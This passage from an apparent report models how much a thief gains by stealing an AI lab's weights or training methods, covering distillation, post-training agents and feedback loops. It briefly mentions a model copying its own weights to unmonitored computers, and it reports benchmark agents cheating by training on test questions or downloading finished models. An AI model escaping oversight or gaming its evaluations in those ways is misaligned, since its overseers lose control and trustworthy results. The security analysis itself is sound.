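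Rich countries have added researchers for decades, so in these models their growth should have kept speeding up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and changed Romer's model so that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, noted that a constant trend fits American income per person reasonably well over more than a century, even though research and education intensified. He found this puzzling, at least on the surface, even for models in which extra effort raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, because the effort should still have produced a period of unusually fast growth. The record is therefore clearer evidence against a permanent effect on growth than for a temporary one.

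Jones's law comes from the modified model. Romer's version is the case where the difficulty exponent, β, is exactly zero, so improvements never get harder to find. With any positive β, a permanent rise in research effort speeds up progress only for a time. In the long run, if effort grows by some factor, A is multiplied by that factor raised to the power r. If r is 1 and effort doubles permanently, A ends up twice as high as it would have been and grows at its old rate.

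In some later models, putting a larger share of people into research again raises growth permanently, because the variety of products grows with the population and the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones points out that this requires the variety of products to grow exactly in proportion to the population and β to be zero within each product line. He concluded in 1998 that estimates of the parameters were needed to tell which family of models fits best. For software and AI, the estimates in the previous section suggest that β is positive.

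Using AI researchers can change the answer, because a higher A then also brings more research effort. With a loop gain of ρ, this feedback lowers the effective difficulty exponent from β to β(1−ρ). At a ρ of 1 the exponent is zero, which is Romer's case, and extra effort has a growth effect. Below 1, extra effort has only a level effect, though a larger one than without feedback.

### How fast stolen methods lose their value

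In Jones's law, stolen training methods raise A at once. A stolen research-automating model raises R, but only while it gives the thief better researchers than the thief would otherwise have had. The results in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations from the published equations of Jones and of Cunningham and colleagues, not published estimates.

Suppose, ignoring feedback, that a thief steals methods that triple its A, that its A would have tripled within a year anyway, and that β is 0.5. The theft doesn't change the thief's staff or chips, but the easy improvements have now been made, so its A at first grows at 1/√3, or about 58%, of the ordinary rate. Over the following year its efficiency roughly doubles, while it would have tripled without the theft. The thief is therefore three times as efficient as it would otherwise have been on the day of the theft, twice as efficient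 after a year and 1.3 times as efficient after three. It never falls behind where it would have been, but its lead shrinks because it would eventually have found the stolen methods itself.

With feedback, the stolen methods also go into better models, which add research effort and offset part of the extra difficulty. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the thief's A and the A it would have had. When A triples every year, an x of 1.1 stands for one year of progress. The extra difficulty multiplies the thief's growth rate by e^(−βx). The extra effort multiplies it by e^(βρx), because the loop gain is the size of this benefit relative to the loss from difficulty. Subtracting the growth the thief would have had anyway, g, leaves:

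Change in x per year = g × (e^(−β(1−ρ)x) − 1)

For small x, this is approximately −β(1−ρ)gx. If ρ is below 1, the head start therefore shrinks at a rate of about β(1−ρ)g, with a half-life of about 0.69/[β(1−ρ)g]. If ρ is above 1, it grows at a rate of about β(ρ−1)g.

With β at 0.5 and A tripling every year, g is 1.1. If ρ is 0, the head start halves in about 15 months. If ρ is 0.585, the unrounded loop gain from the calibration in the previous section, it halves in about three years. If ρ is 1, it stays the same size, and if ρ is 1.2, it doubles in a little over six years. The first-order rule is slightly off for a head start as large as a year, so the table uses the full equation.

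| Loop gain (ρ) | Head start at the theft, in months of progress | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.585 | 12 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 13.5 | 17.1 | 21.7 |

The laboratory in the last row has a loop gain ρ of 1.2. Steady growth is unstable when ρ is above 1, so this laboratory would soon have started to accelerate without stealing anything. The stolen methods only make that acceleration start earlier. Even then, the head start takes five years to grow from 12 months to about 22.

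Burtsev arrives at the same rule for a small lead. His equation also includes a delay before an improvement speeds up research, which he sets at half a year in his main scenarios.

Stolen methods leave the thief with harder problems at once but take six months to give it better AI researchers, whereas a stolen model can start work on the day it arrives. With Burtsev's half-year delay added to the first-order rule, a thief of methods loses about a quarter of its head start in that period, whatever the loop gain. With ρ at 0.585, half is gone after about 2.7 years, a little sooner than without the delay. With ρ at 1.2, the head start shrinks first and takes more than three years to regain its original size.

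### A thief with a better AI researcher

Suppose the thief takes a model but no methods, and the model scores 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the thief's own best model. If the index rises by about 15 points a year, the gap is about eight months of progress. Cunningham and colleagues use figures that imply a slightly faster rise. A tripling of A adds about 7 points a year, and the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute adds another 9 or 10. At that rate, the gap would be about seven months.

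At 9% per point, ten points multiply the thief's research effort by 2.4. With λ at 0.5, research immediately goes about 1.5 times as fast. Suppose first that the thief keeps this advantage in effort permanently. The pace still falls back towards normal, because the thief uses up improvements sooner. It is 25% above normal after one year and 7% above after three.

Because λ and β are both 0.5, r is 1, and the thief's A is eventually 2.4 times what it would have been without the theft. That gain is equivalent to about nine and a half months of progress, and half of it, measured in logarithms, arrives in the first 13 months. The permanent rise in effort therefore produces a substantial level effect.

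The calculation leaves out feedback from the thief's own improving methods. That is reasonable as long as its researchers are copies of the stolen model, because new methods don't make a finished model any cleverer, although they may make it cheaper to run. Extra effort that multiplied whatever the thief's own models could do, such as effort from extra chips, would behave differently. If extra chips permanently multiplied effort by 2.4 and ρ were 0.585, the lasting gain would be about 23 months of progress. If ρ were 1, the pace would stay at about 1.5 times its ordinary level, which would be a growth effect.

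A single theft does not give a permanent advantage, though. The thief was improving its own models and would have matched the stolen one eight months later. After that, the theft no longer adds to its research effort. The thief keeps only the discoveries it made with the stolen model during those eight months, and these are a head start in A, which fades like any other.

How much the stolen model discovers depends on how the thief's own models would have improved without it. If the thief would have had no better model until the end of the eight months, its effort is 2.4 times as high for the whole period. If its models would have improved a little every week, the advantage starts at 2.4 times and shrinks to nothing over the eight months. The table shows how many months of progress the thief is ahead of where it would have been without the theft, with ρ at 0 once the stolen model has lost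 its advantage.

| Advantage in research effort | 8 months after the theft | 1 year after that | 3 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times, permanent | 3.4 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 2.4 times for 8 months, then none | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Starts at 2.4 times, dwindles to none over 8 months | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

So stealing a model eight months ahead of the thief's own leaves the thief with methods one and a half to three and a half months ahead, and most of that lead disappears within a few years. The lead shrinks more slowly if the thief uses the discoveries to build its own later models. With this feedback and a ρ of 0.585, a lead of 3.4 months is still 1.7 months after three years, compared with 0.7 months in the table.

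The permanent case in the top row would take repeated theft. For as long as the victim had such models, the thief would have to keep replacing its stolen model with one 10 points better than any it would otherwise have had by then. A spy who stays inside a company can therefore be worth several times as much to the thief as one copied file. In the example, repeated theft gains the thief more than eight months of progress after a few years, compared with less than one month from a single theft.

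A thief that would never have built an equal model also keeps its advantage over what it would have achieved alone. Examples are a criminal group with no research programme and a state whose own models had stopped improving. But 2.4 times a very small research effort is still a small effort, so the thieves that keep the advantage longest may be the least able to use it.

### Which assumptions matter most

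The length of the effort advantage matters more than any parameter in Jones's law. Making the advantage permanent, rather than eight months long, raises the lasting gain from almost nothing to nine and a half months. Outsiders have little evidence about this length, because it depends on how quickly the thief's own models would have improved.

The half-life of stolen methods depends on β, which is harder to measure than r. Growth rates of A and of research effort give only r, the ratio of λ to β, so an r of 1 fits λ and β both at 0.25, both at 0.5 or both at 1. With no feedback, the half-life would be two and a half years if β were 0.25, 15 months if it were 0.5 and under eight months if it were 1. Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the half-life. With β at 0.5, the half-life would be about seven months if A grew tenfold a year and more than three years if A grew 1.5-fold.

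The estimate of 9% a point is probably too high, because it relies on the fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues doubt. If AI had doubled research productivity over the same 16 points, the stolen model would multiply the thief's effort by about 1.5 instead of 2.4. The gain from a permanent advantage would fall from nine and a half months to under five, and the lead after eight months would fall from 3.4 months to 1.6. The loop gain would fall to about 0.3, cutting the half-life of stolen methods with feedback from three years to about 21 months. Both sets of estimates also assume that the thief has enough chips to use the model as widely as the victim does.

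The results so far assume that the thief's own effort would have kept growing fast enough to triple A every year. A head start fades only where the thief could have made the same progress quickly by itself. If a thief's people and chips stay constant, with β at 0.5, no feedback, and A growing at the tripling rate on the day of the theft, its progress slows as improvements get harder, and it would have needed 16 months to triple A. By stealing the tripling, it stays permanently 16 months ahead of where it would have been, although the ratio between its A with and without the theft shrinks from 3 to about 1.4 after five years. In Burtsev's main scenarios, which keep baseline research productivity constant, a brief period above the threshold also leaves a lead that lasts after the period ends.

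The loop gain may also change with capability, in which case a stolen model could change the thief's loop as well as its effort. In the previous section's case, the value of an index point climbed steadily from 2% to the 15% threshold by the time of Opus 4.8. A thief 10 points behind would then have a loop gain of about 0.45. Stealing a model as good as Opus 4.8 would roughly triple its effort, because the points it was missing are the most valuable. If it would otherwise have waited eight months for a model that good, its methods would by then be a little over four months ahead of where they would have been. From that date its loop gain would be 1 with or without the theft, so the lead would stop fading, and it would start to grow if the next points were worth still more.

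A stolen lead grows only if the loop goes above 1, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think it could. The paper models research in several sectors, where progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But these loops run through a whole economy. After a theft, a state with its own chip industry might complete some of them, while a criminal group would have only the software loop.

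## Stealing the weights alone or the training methods as well

A thief who steals only the weights gets AI researchers of a fixed quality. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow, and each may be better than any it could have built. But the copies it runs a year later will be no better unless the thief can improve the stolen model itself. Stealing the training methods provides no researchers on the day of the theft, but it gives the thief the means to make better ones.

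In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen methods give a "generative advantage" because the thief can use them on every model they train afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had stolen it before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. This would have required enough compute, data and engineers, whereas running stolen weights takes little more than chips.

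Stealing the weights alone does not complete the feedback loop. The stolen copies make discoveries that improve the thief's methods, but the thief's AI researchers improve only when it trains, or otherwise produces, a model better than the one it stole.

### How long the thief depends on the stolen model

Jones's law gives the length of this phase. The calculations here are this report's own arithmetic, not published estimates. Suppose that the thief's staff and chips stay constant. The growth rate of its algorithmic efficiency, A, then falls in proportion to A^(−β), which means that A^β rises by the same amount every year. If the thief starts at efficiency A_0 and its growth rate just after the theft is g_0, then after t years:

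(A/A_0)^β = 1 + β × g_0 × t

The thief's methods catch up with those behind the stolen model when A reaches A_s, the victim's efficiency at the time of the theft. Solving for t gives:

t = ((A_s/A_0)^β − 1) / (β × g_0)

The thief from the previous section has models eight months behind the victim's. If A triples every year, the victim's methods are 2.1 times as efficient as the thief's. With β at 0.5 and no stolen model, g_0 is 1.1 and the thief needs about 10 months to catch up. This is longer than eight months because the thief's staff and chips no longer grow. The stolen model raises the thief's research effort 2.4-fold, which makes research about 1.5 times as fast at first, so g_0 rises to 1.7 and the time to catch up falls to about six months.

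The theft therefore shortens the wait by about a third. The saving is the same for a thief who is further behind, because the stolen model multiplies g_0 by the same factor whatever the gap. If the thief's staff and chips kept growing as before, the wait would fall from eight months to five and a half. The result depends more on the exponents. With λ and β both at 0.25, the thief needs seven months with the model and nine without it. With both at 1, it needs five months with the model and twelve without it. If the stolen model raised effort only 1.5-fold, the wait with it would be about eight months instead of six.

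All these figures assume the thief can use as much compute on a training run as the victim did. A thief with half as much needs methods twice as efficient as the victim's to produce an equal model. It would need about 15 months with the stolen model and 23 without it.

A thief who also has the training methods starts at A_s but still has to train a model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as an illustrative training time. The table adds those three months to each case and assumes that the thief can use the stolen methods immediately.

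| What the thief steals | Pace of research just after the theft (before it = 1) | Months until its methods match the victim's | Months until it has trained an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Weights | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Methods | 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 1.1 | 0 | 3 |

A thief that steals only the methods improves them more slowly than it improved its own, because they already include the easy discoveries. A thief that also steals the weights starts from the victim's level and progresses slightly faster than it did before the theft. Both can close the loop after one training run, in a third of the time that a thief with only the weights needs. Whether progress then accelerates still depends on the loop gain.

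Assuming that a thief could use stolen methods immediately overstates their value. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory that copies an innovation also needs time to find out what works. However, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and a complete set of stolen methods would spare a thief many such experiments.

### What a thief can learn from the weights

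To run a stolen model, the thief has to know its architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. The online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* considers a thief who has only the weights file. The file would list the model's blocks of numbers with their sizes, and probably a useful name for each, from which an engineer could infer much of the architecture. If the model used one standard activation function (the simple formula applied between layers), the thief could try each candidate and keep whichever scored best.

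An architecture with many unpublished features would be far harder to reconstruct. One contributor guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, and noted that getting Gemma to work properly had taken a fair-sized effort even though its developers had published a description and a faulty implementation. These are guesses by anonymous contributors, and the range is too wide to plan on, but a thief who has only the weights may not yet be able to use them.

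A thief who can run the model knows its architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also accept that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But much of what they count as algorithmic insight leaves little trace in the weights, including how to clean and select data, how performance grows with compute, and how to turn a raw model into a useful one. The weights also contain no record of failed experiments, so a thief would have to repeat them.

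The model might itself have learned some of the training methods. Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes a company that trains a model on its internal documents, or lets it keep learning while it works. The company's trade secrets would then be in the weights, and a thief could extract them by asking the model. A reader of the post doubted that companies include such documents in the training data, and thought that even a copy taken before the final stages of training might not reveal the secrets.

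Automating research makes it more likely that a model's weights will contain knowledge of the company's training methods. A model that does much of a company's research reads its code and results every day, but that knowledge enters the weights only if the company later trains on records of the work. It would have reason to, because a model that knew the company's own systems would be a better researcher there. Such a model would also be more valuable to steal, and a thief who took only the weights would get some of the methods too.

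### Training new models on the stolen model's answers

A thief can also train another model on the stolen model's outputs, which is called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Rivals can distill each other's models without stealing any weights, by sending questions and keeping the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages that five Chinese firms had collected in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

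*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a small open model on worked solutions from three commercial models. The small model's score on a test of school mathematics problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% when it was trained only on questions and final answers. On MATH, a harder test, its score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16% with worked solutions, and to 11% with answers alone. The reasoning in the solutions therefore helped a lot on the easier test but little on the harder one, at least for a model of this size.

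Larger students keep much more of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into models of several sizes. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI concludes from these results and evidence from other models that distillation might cut the compute needed to reach a broad set of capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. None of the four students that Epoch compares matched R1 on any of three tests.

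Estimates of how much time this saves are rougher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a calculation by IFP, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories should have a lead of about 13 months because they have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft likewise thinks that the gap could almost double without distillation. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

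IFP's calculation rests partly on the same R1 experiments, so it does not independently confirm Epoch's view. Nathan Lambert disagrees with its emphasis. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese laboratories' results, or that its effect can easily be expressed in months. Anthropic cannot say precisely how much the laboratories gained. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News only that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

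A thief with the weights is in a better position to distil the model than any of these firms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence suggesting that new defences have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, these defences mainly protect the transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for distillation. Nobody can hide those transcripts, close accounts or limit usage when the model runs on the thief's own chips. The thief can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word. Lambert notes that the original form of distillation needs these probabilities and that companies do not expose them to customers.

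The new defences therefore make stolen weights more valuable to a distiller, though perhaps not by much. ChinaTalk points out that other models can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers can still see most of the actions a coding agent takes, and code is easy to check by running it.

To leave the fixed-quality phase, the thief needs a model better than the teacher, and distillation may not produce one. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly told his staff in July that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap with the frontier, and that they would struggle to surpass the frontier with it. The main technical reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now use more than half their compute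 on such techniques. Lambert explains that a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's outputs cannot replace them. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a new model a starting point, and that the large gains in capability come from reinforcement learning afterwards.

Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time stronger than the larger Opus, and he attributes this largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. But Anthropic could combine Opus's answers with its own training methods, whereas a thief who took only the weights would have to rely on the methods it already had.

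The stolen model could still help with the reinforcement learning. Some of the requests that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as rewards for training another model. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude this way during a live training run, because its access was scattered over so many accounts. A thief with the weights would not have that problem and could run the stolen model as a grader throughout its own model's training. It would still have to design the tasks and supply the computing power for all the attempts.

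### Why anyone would steal weights alone

Banerjee lists seven points about motives for stealing a leading model's weights, and the first two are reasons not to bother. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. It would also learn little about how to do AI research. The remaining points are:

- The thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance, weapons or other harm.
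- It could sell the file to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts that the file would be worth so much when open models are close behind.
- It could use a model that the victim has not yet released.
- The thief might be the model itself, copying its own weights to computers where nobody monitors it.
- An activist might publish the weights out of a belief in open models.

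Banerjee imagines a future in which OpenAI uses an unreleased model, GPT-8, internally to do AI research five times as fast. A country that stole the model could speed up its own research fivefold and would find it much easier to leapfrog its rivals. Banerjee thinks the model might not be worth stealing if it gave no such speed-up.

This fits with his view that weights give little insight into research. The thief gets research labour but no explanation of how the victim produced it. In the example of the thief eight months behind, a fivefold pace would cut the time needed to develop methods as good as the victim's from 10 months to two. If the thief never trained a better model, its researchers would face harder and harder problems with the same ability, and within a year its pace would fall from five times what it was before the theft to about 1.3 times. The thief would keep the fivefold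 speed-up only if it used the first months to build a successor.

A thief with fewer chips than the victim would also get less than the fivefold speed-up, because it would run fewer copies and test fewer of their ideas.

### Whether the methods come with the weights

Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too. A contributor to the online discussion made the same point about the code, and thought the architecture would not be hard to work out from part of it. If they are right, few thieves would have the weights alone, and most would need three months rather than nine to close the loop in the table.

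Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the best reasons to think that a thief who can steal the weights could steal the training methods too. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across researchers' computers, documents, messages and memories. Important ideas can also be very short, and participants in their workshop of 20 experts thought that a discovery as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The participants rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. In RAND's scheme, a company that wants to protect its methods has to protect its models first and then add further measures, so a thief who gets past the protections on the models has already defeated some of the protections on the methods.

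But a working training process takes more than ideas. Its code can run to tens of thousands of lines, and some of the skill needed to use it is not written down. Companies can also divide the work so that few people know all of it. A thief who breaks into the servers that run a finished model finds the weights and the software that runs them, but not necessarily the training code.

How the thief got the weights therefore matters. A state with spies inside the company for months could collect the training methods as well. A state would get only the weights if somebody passed the file on, as several of Banerjee's motives would lead a person to do. It might buy the file, or download it after an activist published it. A model that copied itself out might also have only its weights, unless it took the code too or had learned the methods in training.

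Methods can also leak from a company whose weights are secure. Amodei's new restricted clusters are for Anthropic's most sensitive models, and the company is still only planning to move more of its research into similar environments. Until that move is complete, Anthropic's methods may be easier to steal than its weights, and in this section's example the methods are worth more to a thief who can train its own models.

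## Improvements that need a new training run and those that do not

A thief can improve its research without training a new model by running the stolen model more cheaply, giving it better tools, or training it a little further. Other improvements require a full training run, which means training a new model from scratch, usually over several months.

A training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns the resulting "base model" into a useful assistant or agent. A thief can continue post-training from where the victim stopped, but it generally has to start again from pretraining to use a new architecture or better pretraining data.

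| Improvement | Training it needs | What research gains | Where the gains run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper inference, for example storing the weights with fewer digits (quantization) | None | More AI researchers on the same chips | When cheaper running makes the model worse |
| Better prompts, tools and scaffolds (software that divides a job among copies of the model and checks their work) | Little or none | Each AI researcher finishes more and longer tasks | At what the weights can already do, and at the extra running cost |
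| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | From a few hours on one chip to a large share of a company's compute | AI researchers get better at the work the thief trains them for | Where success is hard to check or good training data is scarce |
| New architecture, better pretraining data, larger scale | A full run | More capable AI researchers across many tasks | No known limit close by, but each gain arrives a training run late |

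All four feed back into research, so a thief that never trains a new model still has a feedback loop. This loop is faster than the victim's because a better prompt takes effect within minutes, but it can only improve what one set of weights can do.

### Gains on a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., December 2023) was the first systematic survey of these gains. It covered five kinds of technique: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, it converted each gain into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute a model needs to reach a certain score with the technique, and C′ is the training compute a model would need to reach the same score without it.

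One of the survey's examples is Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, and the fine-tuning cost about 0.1% as much as pretraining. Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

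The measure makes these gains look broader than they are. Training a model to follow instructions improved its scores on tests of that skill by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests. The researchers took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. They also could not say how large the combined gain from all the techniques would be.

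Some techniques also make the model much more expensive to run. Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers improved results on a mathematics test by more than a 26-fold increase in compute would, but made each answer about 200 times as costly. One agent scaffold multiplied running costs by about 80, so a thief with enough chips for 10,000 plain copies of a model could run only 125 copies in that scaffold. That might be worthwhile for tasks that a plain copy cannot do at all, but for other tasks the thief would give up most of its AI researchers.

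The survey compares enhanced models with plain ones from 2023 or earlier. A company in 2026 has already fine-tuned its best model extensively, so the stolen weights include many of those gains and the thief cannot add them again.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of gains in inference efficiency, using work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on the prices of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Excluding the effect of better hardware, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). A thief that keeps the old weights probably could not match that rate, because the estimate compares different models that reach the same score, and part of the fall presumably comes from newly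 trained models. If it did match the rate, it would have 3.2 times as many AI researchers after a year, which would make research about twice as fast with the parallel-work exponent, λ, at 0.6.

A finished model can also search for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to suggest changes, scores the results and builds on the best ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that this happens at inference time, with no training on the problem. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices of 54 sizes using fewer multiplications. It matched the best known method for 38 sizes and beat it for 14.

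Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running a language model, so a method that needs fewer multiplications could make a thief's AI researchers cheaper to run. But each saving is small. The number of multiplications fell from 33 to 32 for one matrix size and from 66 to 63 for another, and a method with fewer multiplications is not always faster on a real chip. The search also works only where a program can score the answers automatically, and its discoveries do not make the language model more capable.

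### Agents that do the further training

A thief that wants to go beyond prompts and tools can train the stolen model further, and might use copies of the model to do the work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do post-training. Each agent got a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours on one data-centre chip. The agents had to find their own data, choose a method and write the code. The study used four base models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

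The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions post-trained by the models' own developers scored 51.1%. Agents had improved quickly, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had reached only 9.9%. But when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training, a gain about two thirds as large as the best agent's.

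Agents did much better on narrow goals with clear scores. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of function calling (writing commands that other software can execute). Google's own version scored 67%, but Google had built a general-purpose assistant, while the agent had trained for this one test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of improving the one they were given. A thief that left post-training to its AI researchers would have to catch such cheating, or it would mistake false gains for real ones.

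*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports newer results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained it to an average score of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developers' version. The agent's model scored higher on function calling (93.5% against 84%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). These figures are not comparable with the March average over four models, but the gap to human post-training seems to be closing fastest where answers are easy to check.

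Rank and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% with an open-source one. The choice of scaffold made no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. Judging by these two cases, a thief who takes only the weights, without the victim's scaffold, could lose more than half of the model's usefulness for such work, or none of it.

A model can be trained to get better at post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) points out that several recent systems raised their PostTrainBench scores by improving the workflow around the agent. RSI-Dojo instead generates many executable post-training tasks and trains the model on records of agents working on them. A thief could use the same loop, the shortest one that changes the weights, to make a stolen model better at training itself further.

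Nobody has shown how much this loop can improve a model at the scale of the leading ones. The models in these tests have at most four billion parameters and start without post-training, whereas a stolen model has already been post-trained by experts. Post-training is also far more expensive than in 2023, because leading companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning. A thief can do a little post-training on almost any budget, but matching the victim's effort would be expensive.

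Data may also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* notes that companies now get good data partly by paying human experts for examples, which stops working once a model is better than the experts. The model then has to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of better than human quality. Chan and colleagues consider AI research a favourable case because agents can quickly test whether a change helps, but they leave open how widely the approach works elsewhere.

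### Efficiency and capability

More copies of a model and a more capable model help research in different ways. In the simple equation for full automation, they are interchangeable, so enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

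Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks, so it determines how much AI labour a laboratory has. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

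Adding AI labour without widening the range of tasks AI can do eventually stops helping. If AI can do half the tasks, a laboratory with unlimited AI labour would move all its human researchers to the other half. In Tadepalli's model, with his preferred value for how well tasks substitute for each other, total research effort could then reach about six times what the people would achieve alone, however many more copies of the AI the laboratory ran. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

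If AI can do nearly every task but the chips supply only as much labour as the human staff, research effort can at most double, however capable the model is. A thief with excellent stolen weights and few chips is close to this case. The theft immediately widens the range of tasks the thief's AI can do, but further gains require more chips or better efficiency.

Progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips and staff only if both improve quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli's two conditions are:

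Efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

Capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

A 1% rise in A, the level of AI technology, increases the work done per unit of compute by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. σ measures how easily work on one task replaces work on another, and it rises from 0, where no replacement is possible, towards 1. Difficulty (β) and duplication (λ) enter both conditions as they do in Jones's law, and the efficiency returns are r calculated for running models instead of training them.

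Tadepalli estimates the first ratio by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold, by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. This gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. For the second he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. His estimate of the capability returns is 3.45.

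Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their published ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is not a probability. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimates of efficiency growth, which differ more than tenfold. The estimate based on inference prices is 1.17 a year in logarithms, while the estimate based on training gains that do not depend on scale is 0.09.

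The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck also depends on an unusual definition of efficiency. Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as efficiency, whereas Eth and Davidson count it as capability. If a thief fine-tunes a stolen model to write better training code, Tadepalli would count this as a gain in efficiency, even though each copy costs as much to run as before.

His growth rates come from years in which companies kept training new models, so they apply to a thief that can do the same. If the thief only keeps using the stolen weights, efficiency would rise until it had exhausted the ways to run and tune them with less compute. Capability would rise only as far as new tools and further training of those weights let the model do new tasks. In Tadepalli's model, either limit is enough to end the acceleration.

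### How long one turn of the loop takes

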